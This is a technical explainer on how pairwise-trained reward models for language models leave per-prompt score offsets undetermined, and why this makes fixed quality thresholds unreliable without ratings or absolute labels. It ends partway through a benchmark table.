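# Can reward model scores certify quality at a fixed threshold?

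## What a reward model is and what a threshold asks of it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better one, and a reward model can learn from many such choices. It can then score millions of responses that no person will read. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model step by step so that its responses get higher scores.

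A reward model gives each answer a single score, which makes it easy to set a threshold. A company might release only the answers that score above 2, or call a chatbot fit for use once 95% of its answers score above 2. Whether such a threshold can support a claim about quality depends first on where the scores come from.

### From a language model to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that last layer. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did this for its chat models, using a new layer that outputs one number and leaving the rest of the architecture unchanged. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets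 out with code, the new layer is linear. It multiplies each entry in the hidden state of the response's last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. Meta also started its reward models from saved copies of the chat model, reasoning that a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might give higher scores to hallucinations (fluent inventions).

The training data consist of comparisons. Each one holds a prompt, two responses to that prompt and a record of which response an annotator preferred; Meta gathered about 1.4 million. To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams:

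P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that an annotator picks y₁. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if y₁ scores 1 point higher than y₂, and to 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

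Training adjusts the weights of the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the computer works out a penalty, the loss:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other one. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than its rival, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the loss does not directly tell anyone whether a response is good in absolute terms. Scores of 1 and 3 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 101 and 103, so the data leave an offset undetermined for every prompt.

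The formula also depends on assumptions about how people choose, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a score gap measures how lopsided the annotators' vote would be. This is a slightly odd unit for quality, because a response that differs from another only by one corrected typo could earn a large gap if nearly everybody prefers the corrected version.

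After training, the model can give any single response a numerical score without a pair to compare. This makes a threshold possible, even though the training data contained no judgements of single responses.

Several other kinds of scorer are also called reward models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes the design above from generative reward models, which assess a response by generating text, and from implicit ones. An implicit reward model, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) explains, has no extra layer and derives the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the response. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to compare or grade answers. Correctness classifiers, which the textbook calls "outcome reward models", are trained on answers individually labeled right or wrong, and they predict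 the probability that an answer is correct. A classifier's score of 0.9 is therefore intended to mean a 90% chance that the answer is correct. Pairwise training gives a score of 0.9 no intended meaning for a single answer, so a result about thresholds on classifier scores is at most weak evidence about thresholds on the scores of pairwise-trained models.

### Ranking, selecting from a pool, accepting at a fixed number

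Reward models are used throughout the later stages of language-model training, from data curation to online reinforcement learning, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for them. These uses differ in how much they require of the score.

Ranking responses to one prompt requires the least of a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or cubing them all would not change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking.

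Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Zhao derives that the ideal trained model then gives each response a probability proportional to π(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), where π(y | x) is the probability under the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling the scores changes these probabilities. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt does not, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Neither best-of-n nor this form of training therefore depends on the offset that pairwise data leave undetermined.

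Best-of-n always returns a response, so the one it selects isn't guaranteed to be good. On a hard prompt, it may be the least bad of n bad answers. In the experiments in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025), the number of selected responses that fell short of a minimum standard more than doubled as n went from 1 to 32.

Selecting a share of a pool requires more. Suppose a developer wants to train on the best tenth of a large collection of prompts with responses. Responses to different prompts are now ranked against each other. If the answers to an arithmetic question score 1 and 2 and the answers to a request for a poem score 5 and 6, a filter that keeps the top half keeps both poems, even if one poem is poor and both arithmetic answers are right. Pool selection therefore needs scores that are comparable across prompts. The scores need no absolute meaning, since adding a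 constant to every score in the pool leaves the selection unchanged. *DEFT* (2026) uses a filter of this type that ranks the whole dataset and keeps the subset with the lowest values, though its reward comes from the distribution of preference-related tokens and not from a standard reward model.

With a fixed threshold, the developer chooses the number in advance and accepts whatever reaches it, however many or few responses that turns out to be. This is the rule behind gating (releasing or blocking a response), auditing and any kind of certification. Current examples mostly use scorers other than preference reward models:

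- *FineInstructions* (2026) filters synthetic training data with a small judge model that grades from 1 to 5, and keeps everything with a grade of 4 or more.
- *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate built on a safety classifier. Prompts with a harmfulness probability below 0.3 go straight to the language model, and the gate blocks those at 0.9 or above. In between, the language model answers, and the response gets out only if its own harmfulness probability is below 0.5.
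- *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports a trial with a cutoff of 0.5 on an automatic image score. Of 357,300 samples, 204,181 passed, or 57.1%. Nobody chose 57.1%; it followed from the cutoff, whereas in pool selection the developer sets the share and the cutoff follows.

In an older case, Llama 2, Meta used reward models that did learn from preferences, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as possibly dangerous or the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

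Only a fixed threshold requires a given score to mean the same thing across prompts and over time. A score's meaning can change over time when developers replace the reward model. Meta, for example, trained better reward models as new batches of comparisons came in, and at each round it picked the best response using the best reward model available. Each new model could rank the responses afresh, but a cutoff of 0.15 on the old model has no automatic equivalent on the new one.

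### Counting the errors of a threshold

To find out how well a threshold works, someone has to judge a sample of responses independently of the scores, and these judgements are the quality labels. For example, 700 of 1,000 responses might be labelled good and 300 bad, and the threshold might accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Score at or above the threshold: accepted | Score below the threshold: rejected | Total |
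|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 560 | 140 (false rejections) | 700 |
| Bad responses | 60 (false acceptances) | 240 | 300 |
| All responses | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

A false acceptance is a bad response that passes the threshold, and a false rejection is a good response that fails it. Coverage is the share of all responses that pass, here 620 of 1,000, or 62%. Selective error is the share of passing responses that are bad, here 60 of 620, or 9.7%.

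The 60 false acceptances are 20% of the bad responses, 6% of all responses and 9.7% of the accepted ones, and these figures are easy to confuse. Rho and Lee, for instance, describe the false positive rate (the 20%) as the frequency at which misaligned responses are shown to the user. Strictly, it is the share of bad responses that are accepted. How often users see a bad response also depends on how many of the responses are bad. If only 300 of the 1,000 responses were good, the same threshold with the same two rates would accept 240 good responses and 140 bad ones, and the selective error would rise from 9.7% to 37%.

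The same arithmetic applies to Meta's cutoff. *Llama 2* gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on the company's safety test set. Unsafe responses are the class to detect, so 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. The share of unsafe responses above the cutoff depends on how common they are in the whole test set. If 10% of the test responses were unsafe, about 5% of those above the cutoff would be; if 50% were, about 33% would be. Meta used the cutoff to decide which reward to apply during training, where low recall may be tolerable, but it would be weak assurance that responses scoring above 0.15 are safe.

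Coverage and selective error come from selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two approaches: fix the tolerable error and accept as much as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the error. Certification takes the first approach, but it still needs both coverage and error, because a threshold so high that almost nothing passes can meet nearly any error target and be useless.

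A certificate is a statement, with a stated confidence, that the selective error at a threshold is below a target. The 9.7% in the table is not yet a certificate, because it comes from a single sample and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. If the 1,000 responses were drawn at random from the stream the threshold will be applied to, and the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the selective error is below 12%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early example with an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They counted an error when the right label was missing from the classifier's five best guesses. They guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9%, while the classifier still answered for almost 60% of the test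 images.

### Good by which standard

People can disagree about the quality of a written response. The textbook on RLHF prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and contrasts the question of which is better with the question of who is president of the United States. The second question has a right answer, but the first is a matter of preference, and people will differ.

Correctness is the easiest standard to certify where it applies, since a checker or an expert can label each answer separately. Safety can also be judged one response at a time, once someone has written down what the policy forbids. Rated helpfulness needs a scale, a group of raters and a decision about which ratings count as good. Preference is a relation between two responses, so "92% of the accepted responses are preferred" has no definite meaning by itself. A certificate based on preference has to name the response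 or system used for comparison, as well as the people who judge.

These standards can conflict. A flat refusal of a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful, and Meta built two reward models partly because helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. If someone relabelled the 1,000 responses in the table by a different standard, the scores and the 62% coverage would stay the same, but the selective error could be anything. So a certificate of "quality" has no definite meaning unless it names the standard. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) recommend settling this before any statistics. Their procedure is to identify the risks of the particular application and how much error of each type its owners will tolerate, then collect labelled examples, and then choose the cutoff. They tried it on an automatic measure of faithfulness, meaning whether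 an answer sticks to its source text, with human labels for hallucination as the standard. Faithfulness scores differ from preference rewards, but the order of the steps does not depend on the scorer.

### One response or a whole system

Selective error is a rate over many responses, so the certificate covers the accepted responses as a group rather than each one individually. In the example, 9.7% of the accepted responses are bad, but a response that barely clears the threshold may well be riskier than one that clears it by a wide margin. Certifying a particular response would require either checking it or converting its score into a trustworthy probability that it is good.

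Certifying a system can mean certifying the language model together with its gate, or the language model alone. For the model with its gate, the right measure is selective error, along with some plan for the 38% of responses that the gate holds back. Rho and Lee suggest passing such cases to a human agent. The model alone is judged by its average score or by the share of its answers that pass, which is not the same as the share that are good. In the example, 62% pass and 70% are good.

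A more direct way to score a whole system is to have people compare it with other systems. Sun and colleagues point out that this method and reward-model training use the same Bradley–Terry formula but very different evidence. In the public chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, 130 models had met in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model training, an individual response typically appears in one comparison, and a new response appears in none. The reward score of a new response is therefore a network's prediction based on votes on other responses, whereas a system's arena score summarises votes on that system.

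## What pairwise training leaves undetermined, and which labels fix it

In pairwise training data, the better of two answers counts as the winner, whether both are wrong or both are excellent. Training therefore leaves an offset in each prompt's scores undetermined, and this offset can make a fixed threshold useless without affecting the measures developers usually check.

### The offset

The proof takes a few lines. Let r be any reward model and c any function that assigns a number to each prompt, and define a second reward model by

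r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, so the two models have the same loss on every comparison. Pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, depends only on the sign of the difference, so it is also the same. Best-of-n picks the same response with either model, because both rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. This is true however large c(x) is and however much it varies between prompts.

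A threshold is different. Take two prompts with one good and one bad answer each:

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap | Predicted preference for the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Prompt B with 2.5 added | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

With the original scores, a threshold of 0.8 accepts A's bad answer and rejects B's good one. No threshold fixes both errors, because it would have to be above 1.0 to reject A's bad answer and no higher than 0.5 to accept B's good one. After adding 2.5 to B's scores, a threshold of 2 separates good from bad on both prompts. Some threshold works if and only if the amount added is strictly between 0.5 and 4.5. The loss is 0.127 per comparison whatever amount is added, so training doesn't favor the amounts that allow a working threshold.

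More data of the same type would not help either, because the cancellation happens in every comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant, but their setting allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. If both responses always answer the same prompt, no comparison links the scores on one prompt to those on another, so each prompt has its own constant.

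### The scale

Multiplying all the scores by 2 does change the loss. In the example, it would raise the predicted preference from 88% to 98%, which increases the loss if 88% of annotators really choose the good answer. So pairwise data do determine a scale, at least in theory.

An assumption about noise fixes the unit of the score. Sun and colleagues show that if the random part of people's judgements has a spread of b, the probability of preferring y₁ is σ( (u₁ − u₂) / b ), where u₁ and u₂ are the true utilities. Only the ratio matters, so score differences measure utility differences in units of b, the noisiness of the annotators. If a developer hires new annotators whose judgements are twice as noisy, two answers whose scores used to differ by 2 points now differ by 1, although neither answer has changed.

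The gap between two responses' scores also depends on how developers process the labels. If four of five annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If the developer first replaces the five votes with the majority verdict, the comparison counts as unanimous, and a larger gap always fits better. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models both ways and found smaller gaps in the model that learned from vote shares.

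The theory breaks down when the labels are perfectly separable, meaning that some assignment of scores puts the preferred response on top in every training comparison. Scaling up such scores always lowers the loss, which is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. The loss never reaches zero, so there is no best scale to converge to. The gaps keep growing, ever more slowly, until something else stops them, such as a penalty on large weights or the end of training. This is a realistic concern because a typical response appears in only one comparison with one recorded verdict, and a large network may be able to fit nearly all of these verdicts. Two training runs on identical data could then rank every response the same way but need different thresholds because one run lasted longer.

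If every score is stretched by the same factor, multiplying the threshold by that factor restores the original decisions. Offsets that differ between prompts are a more serious problem, because no change to a single threshold can undo them. The stretch may also vary between types of prompt. Annotators agree more about arithmetic than about poems, so the same difference in quality may produce a wider score gap for arithmetic than for poems.

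Some methods collect or infer the strength of a preference to improve the gaps between scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better, and coded the answers as m = 1, 2 or 3. They tried two ways of using m. One, which Meta had introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap inside the loss, so a "much better" response needs a larger lead to achieve the same loss. The other multiplies the loss by m, so clear-cut comparisons count for more. The multiplied version scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which measures pairwise accuracy, against 91.5% for both the subtracted version and the plain loss. Both versions use only the difference between two scores on one prompt, so they leave the offset undetermined.

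*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from clues such as how long the annotator took, assuming that quick choices often indicate strong preferences. Because some people are slower than others, the method compares response times only within a group, such as the choices of a single annotator. It sorts the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to produce score gaps in the same order, with the largest gap for the fastest choice. In simulations it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

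ResponseRank also adds an artificial entry with a fixed value of zero to the end of every sorted list. The entries are gaps, so the zero represents a pair of equally good responses and doesn't provide the missing reference point for how good they are. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings of this type can, under reasonable assumptions, identify the utility function up to a linear transformation, so its unit and origin remain conventions. If the two responses in each comparison share a prompt, c(x) cancels here too, and every prompt again has its own origin.

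### Why correct order is enough for optimization

Reward models are useful despite this, and there is a good argument for why. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call a learned reward order-consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs, it gives a higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Such a reward equals h(r), where r is the true reward and h is an increasing function. Applying h changes the predicted preference probabilities but never the winner of best-of-n.

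The argument does not justify a threshold, for two reasons. First, order consistency as they define it covers responses to different prompts, and same-prompt comparisons can neither train nor test that part. Second, even a perfect order over all prompts would not show which responses are good. If a model ranked 1,000 responses perfectly, the ranking could be the same whether the top 900 were good or only the top 10. Some cutoff would separate the good responses from the bad without error, but someone has to judge individual responses to find it.

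Sun and colleagues used their argument to justify a simpler training method, which also shows that a loss can fix the offset and still get it wrong. They split each comparison into two training examples, one response labelled "won" and one labelled "lost", and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The score is the log-odds of winning. Because the classifier scores each response separately, c(x) no longer cancels. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so for each prompt the loss is lowest when the offset makes the average predicted chance of winning 50%. A prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two terrible ones therefore end up with the same average predicted chance of winning, and the scores lose real differences in quality between prompts.

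This does no harm in best-of-n selection. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally selected better responses than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Other reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators and also judged the results.

### Can the network settle the offset by itself?

One objection to the proof is that a real reward model can't add an arbitrary number to each prompt's scores, because it uses one set of weights for all prompts and computes every score from features of the text. After training, each prompt does have a definite offset, which may be sensible if the network generalizes sensibly.

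This argument has some merit, because pairwise training relies on generalization even for ranking. With so few comparisons per response, the data alone could not rank two responses to the same prompt that were never compared. The network fills the gap by giving similar scores to similar texts, which often works. Why, then, should we trust it to get the order right but not the offset?

If the network generalizes badly and puts responses in the wrong order, its accuracy drops on comparisons the developer held out of training. A bad offset doesn't change the result of any same-prompt comparison, in training or held out, so the developer can't detect it this way.

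If the features are fixed and the developer trains only the final layer, the score is a weighted sum of features. Each training step then changes the weights in proportion to the features of the preferred response minus those of its rival. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic or difficulty, has the same value for both responses and cancels out, so its weight stays at its initial value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. The offset comes from this leftover weight and from the weights the network learned to separate responses. For example, if annotators prefer answers that show their working, the network learns to score such answers higher. Wrong answers to a mathematics prompt then all get high scores if they all show their working, while a correct one-line answer to a factual question gets a low score. When the whole network trains, the features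 change too, but the loss still does not depend on the offset.

The reply succeeds if we assume that quality depends on the features in the same way for every prompt, with no separate contribution from the prompt. If the training comparisons also vary every relevant feature, they determine all the weights, and the scores become comparable across prompts up to a single constant. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a factual error makes an answer worse on most prompts, and the relevant features may well carry over within a narrow task. But same-prompt comparisons can't confirm it, because a model with a different offset for every prompt would fit them equally well.

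Wang and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their best model started as a regression model that predicted helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They then trained it on comparisons and extrapolated its weights further in the direction that training had moved them. Neither step constrained the scores to the original scale, and on the responses in RewardBench they ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

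### Comparisons across prompts

The smallest change to the labels is to compare responses to different prompts. The gap between response y₁ to prompt x₁ and response y₂ to prompt x₂ contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), which doesn't cancel. In the example above, if an annotator prefers B's good answer to A's bad one, the original scores put B's answer half a point behind, and the loss on this comparison is 0.97. Adding 2.5 to B's scores puts it two points ahead, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss now depends on the offset, so training favors offsets that rank answers correctly across prompts.

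If comparisons between responses to different prompts link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, the separate offsets for each prompt are replaced by a single constant for the whole model. A developer could then rank responses to different prompts. The constant is still arbitrary, so a threshold also needs at least one reference point, such as responses that people have judged to be just acceptable.

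Cross-prompt comparisons may also produce better labels, which is why Sun and colleagues recommend them. Two answers by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. In their model, an annotator chooses correctly with probability σ(β|Δr|), where |Δr| is the true difference in reward and β is the annotator's ability. If rewards within a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, about 67.5% of the labels are correct when βs = 1 and 77.8% when βs = 2. Answers to different prompts differ more on average, and Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, comparing them gives labels at least as accurate on average as comparing answers to the same prompt.

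In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than models trained on as many same-prompt comparisons. The advantage depended on how similar the paired responses were. When the researchers scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the two with middle scores, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a lot. When they paired the best with the worst, the advantage largely disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had about the same average difference in score as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary annotation has the same problem.

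These results are limited evidence about thresholds. Sun and colleagues measured success by best-of-n, which doesn't depend on a prompt's offset, so they showed better ranking within prompts but did not test whether equal scores on different prompts mean equal quality. Their annotators were other reward models, which label a cross-prompt pair by comparing the two scores. If those models had been trained on same-prompt comparisons, these labels would partly reflect the models' own arbitrary offsets.

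People would find it harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a decent sonnet and a correct but clumsy proof. The annotator presumably has to judge how well each response answers its own prompt and then compare the two judgments, so it may be simpler to record the judgments themselves.

### Ratings, grades and harm labels

Regression on ratings fixes the offset. Annotators rate individual responses, and training minimizes the squared difference between score and rating. If a model correctly predicts the average rating of every response, adding a constant c to all its scores raises the expected squared error by c². On a scale that runs only from 0 to 4, an offset of 2.5 would raise the error by 6.25.

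Wang and colleagues could compare the two approaches fairly because their dataset contains both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%, so fixing the level did not reduce ranking accuracy. The two kinds of label are also complementary, because preferences capture distinctions that a five-point scale loses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. The Bradley–Terry model initialized from a regression model reached 93.7%, or 94.1% after the extrapolation, but its scores were no longer on the rating scale.

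Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data because a developer can filter by an absolute threshold, whereas Bradley–Terry models allow only relative filtering. They describe the regression scores as well calibrated because the scores typically stay within the range of the training data and each value has a meaning, such as 3 for "mostly helpful". But staying in range is a weaker property than calibration, since a model that gave every response a 2 would also stay in range. To trust a threshold of 3, a developer would have to check that new responses scored 3 get ratings of about 3, on both easy and hard prompts.

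Raters can also reintroduce a prompt-dependent offset by grading on a curve, for example by calling the best available answer to a difficult question "mostly helpful" even though it is wrong. A regression model that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the offset.

Preference data sometimes contain information about absolute quality that pairwise training discards. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could choose "neither response is valid" if both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. A pairwise loss has no term for this judgement, and Wang and colleagues excluded those annotations.

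Coarser grades may be cheaper to collect than ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Bradley–Terry scores make it hard to set a trustworthy acceptance threshold. Their reward model assigns each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

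Training only on comparisons sets the absolute level of scores badly, even on a bounded scale. The paper derives that such training pushes the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. It therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some of the responses, each tied to its own part of the scale. Training then concentrates a response's probability in the part that matches its label, so two good responses can both land near the top, with the preferred one higher.

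The grades hardly changed benchmark accuracy. Averaged over four benchmarks, it went from 72.6% to 72.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 73.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is roughly what one should expect if the level of the scores is separate from their order, because most reward-model benchmarks test order. A developer who chose between these models by benchmark score would therefore have little reason to pay for the grades, even if they make a threshold usable.

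The cheapest label is a single yes or no. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, trains a separate cost model that gives harmful responses high scores. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and also whether each one is harmful at all. With C for the cost, y₁ for the more harmful response, y₂ for the less harmful one, and s equal to +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, the loss is

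L = −log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(x, y₂) )

The comparison term is the usual one, and the other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. If both responses are harmless and have costs of −1 and −3, the loss is 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs doesn't change the comparison term but raises the loss to 6.27, because both harmless responses now have positive costs.

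Zero also has the advantage that rescaling the costs doesn't move it. If the labels are separable and the costs keep growing in magnitude during training, every other cutoff drifts. A developer who wants a safety margin loses this advantage, because a cutoff such as −2 depends on the scale. At zero, the model predicts equal chances of harm and no harm, so a response with a cost just below zero may have nearly a 50% chance of being harmful, which is far too risky for most uses.

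### Two thresholds per response

With one boundary, yes-or-no labels can fix a point on the scale. With two, they can also fix the scale, and even reveal how much people disagree about a response. Fang and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian reward model, in which the perceived quality of a response varies from one judgement to the next according to a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The model predicts both numbers for every response. Its probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

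P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Comparisons alone determine even less here than in the Bradley–Terry model. As in that model, adding the same constant to both means doesn't change the predicted preference. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels in the fraction. Fang and colleagues state both facts for a constant and factor shared by all prompts, but they also hold when the constant and factor differ from prompt to prompt, provided both responses answer the same one. The scale of a Bradley–Terry model therefore comes from assuming a fixed amount of noise, and it is undetermined when the noise is learned.

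Now add two bars, a low one at τ₁ and a high one at τ₂, and ask of each response whether it clears them. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does. Under the normal distribution,

q₁ = Φ( (m − τ₁) / s ) and q₂ = Φ( (m − τ₂) / s )

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides, and writing z₁ and z₂ for the results, gives two linear equations:

m − τ₁ = s · z₁ and m − τ₂ = s · z₂

Subtracting one from the other eliminates m, and what remains gives s and then m:

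s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and that 84% of judgements place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 2. If the rates were 98% and 50%, z₁ would be 2, so the mean would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be 1. With the low bar alone, we couldn't tell whether the mean and standard deviation were both 2 or both 1, because either would give a rate of 84%.

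The proof assumes that the normal distribution is right and that the bars mean the same on every prompt. It also takes the probabilities q₁ and q₂ as known. A real dataset may contain only one pair of yes-or-no labels per response, so the network has to estimate these probabilities by pooling similar responses. Fang and colleagues show that the estimation error depends on whichever is scarcer, comparisons or bar labels, so collecting more comparisons can't make up for having few judgements of individual responses.

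They first tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations. The model with two bars recovered both, and a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone did not. The two-bar model's advantage shrank as they corrupted more of the bar labels, but it remained when 40% were wrong.

They had no human labels of this type for real responses, so they made labels using scores from either an existing Skywork reward model or DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They placed the two bars at a low and a high quantile of those scores. "Above the high bar" therefore means "among the top-scoring responses in this dataset, according to this scorer", which could include bad responses if the dataset is weak. The Skywork labels are also somewhat circular. Chen and colleagues list Skywork's reward model among those built on the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves a model's offsets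 arbitrary. Cutting its scores at one level for all prompts would carry those offsets into the labels that are supposed to remove them.

On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% for the plain Gaussian model to 82.1% with Skywork labels, but accuracy on another benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 57.7% to 56.3%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the offset or the common scale, so fixing them can't by itself explain the gain on RewardBench. The new model probably learned something from the stronger scorer about which responses are better.

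People have to judge single responses to determine whether a reward model's scores are at the right level, but the experiments suggest that they might not need to judge all of them. With bar labels for only half of the data, the models lost little accuracy on RewardBench.

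## How reward models are tested, and what the tests measure

Developers usually test a reward model the way they trained it, on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Newer tests also check how typos and reformatting affect the model, and whether its predicted preferences match the recorded ones. None of these results would change if someone added one number to every score on one prompt and a different number to every score on another, so a reward model can do well on all of these tests and still have no usable threshold.

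### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher than the other one. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, and guessing gives 50%. A result well below 50% suggests that the model relies on a cue that favors the wrong response.

The best achievable accuracy is often below 100% because annotators disagree. Suppose each label is the choice of one randomly picked annotator, and for each pair of responses, let p be the share of all annotators who would choose the more popular one. A reward model does best by always scoring the more popular response higher, which matches the label with probability p. The best achievable accuracy on the whole test set is therefore the average of p over its pairs. If annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, that average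 is 75%.

This ceiling can be higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. In the example, two annotators agree on 82% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. A reward model can exceed 67% because it can always pick the response that most annotators prefer, which no single annotator does. If we know only that two annotators agree on a share a of the pairs, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, or between 67% and 79% here.

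Reward models may score low on real votes partly because voters disagree, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, collected 16,038 human preference pairs from the public chatbot arena. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tested ten reward models on human preferences from this benchmark, and all ten scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. The same models scored between 83.6% and 95.1% on RewardBench, where one response is better for a checkable reason. We can't tell from the accuracies alone how much of the shortfall on arena votes comes from disagreement among voters and how much from mistakes by the reward models.

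### From RewardBench to RM-Bench and RMB

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues published *RewardBench*, the first widely used test set, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. The rejected response has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. This largely removes disagreement about which response is better, so the highest achievable accuracy depends mainly on how many labels are wrong.

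RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. It has three levels of difficulty, and the hard level tests whether a reward model still picks the factually better response when superficial features could mislead it. The results that Peng and colleagues report show how much this matters:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
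|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
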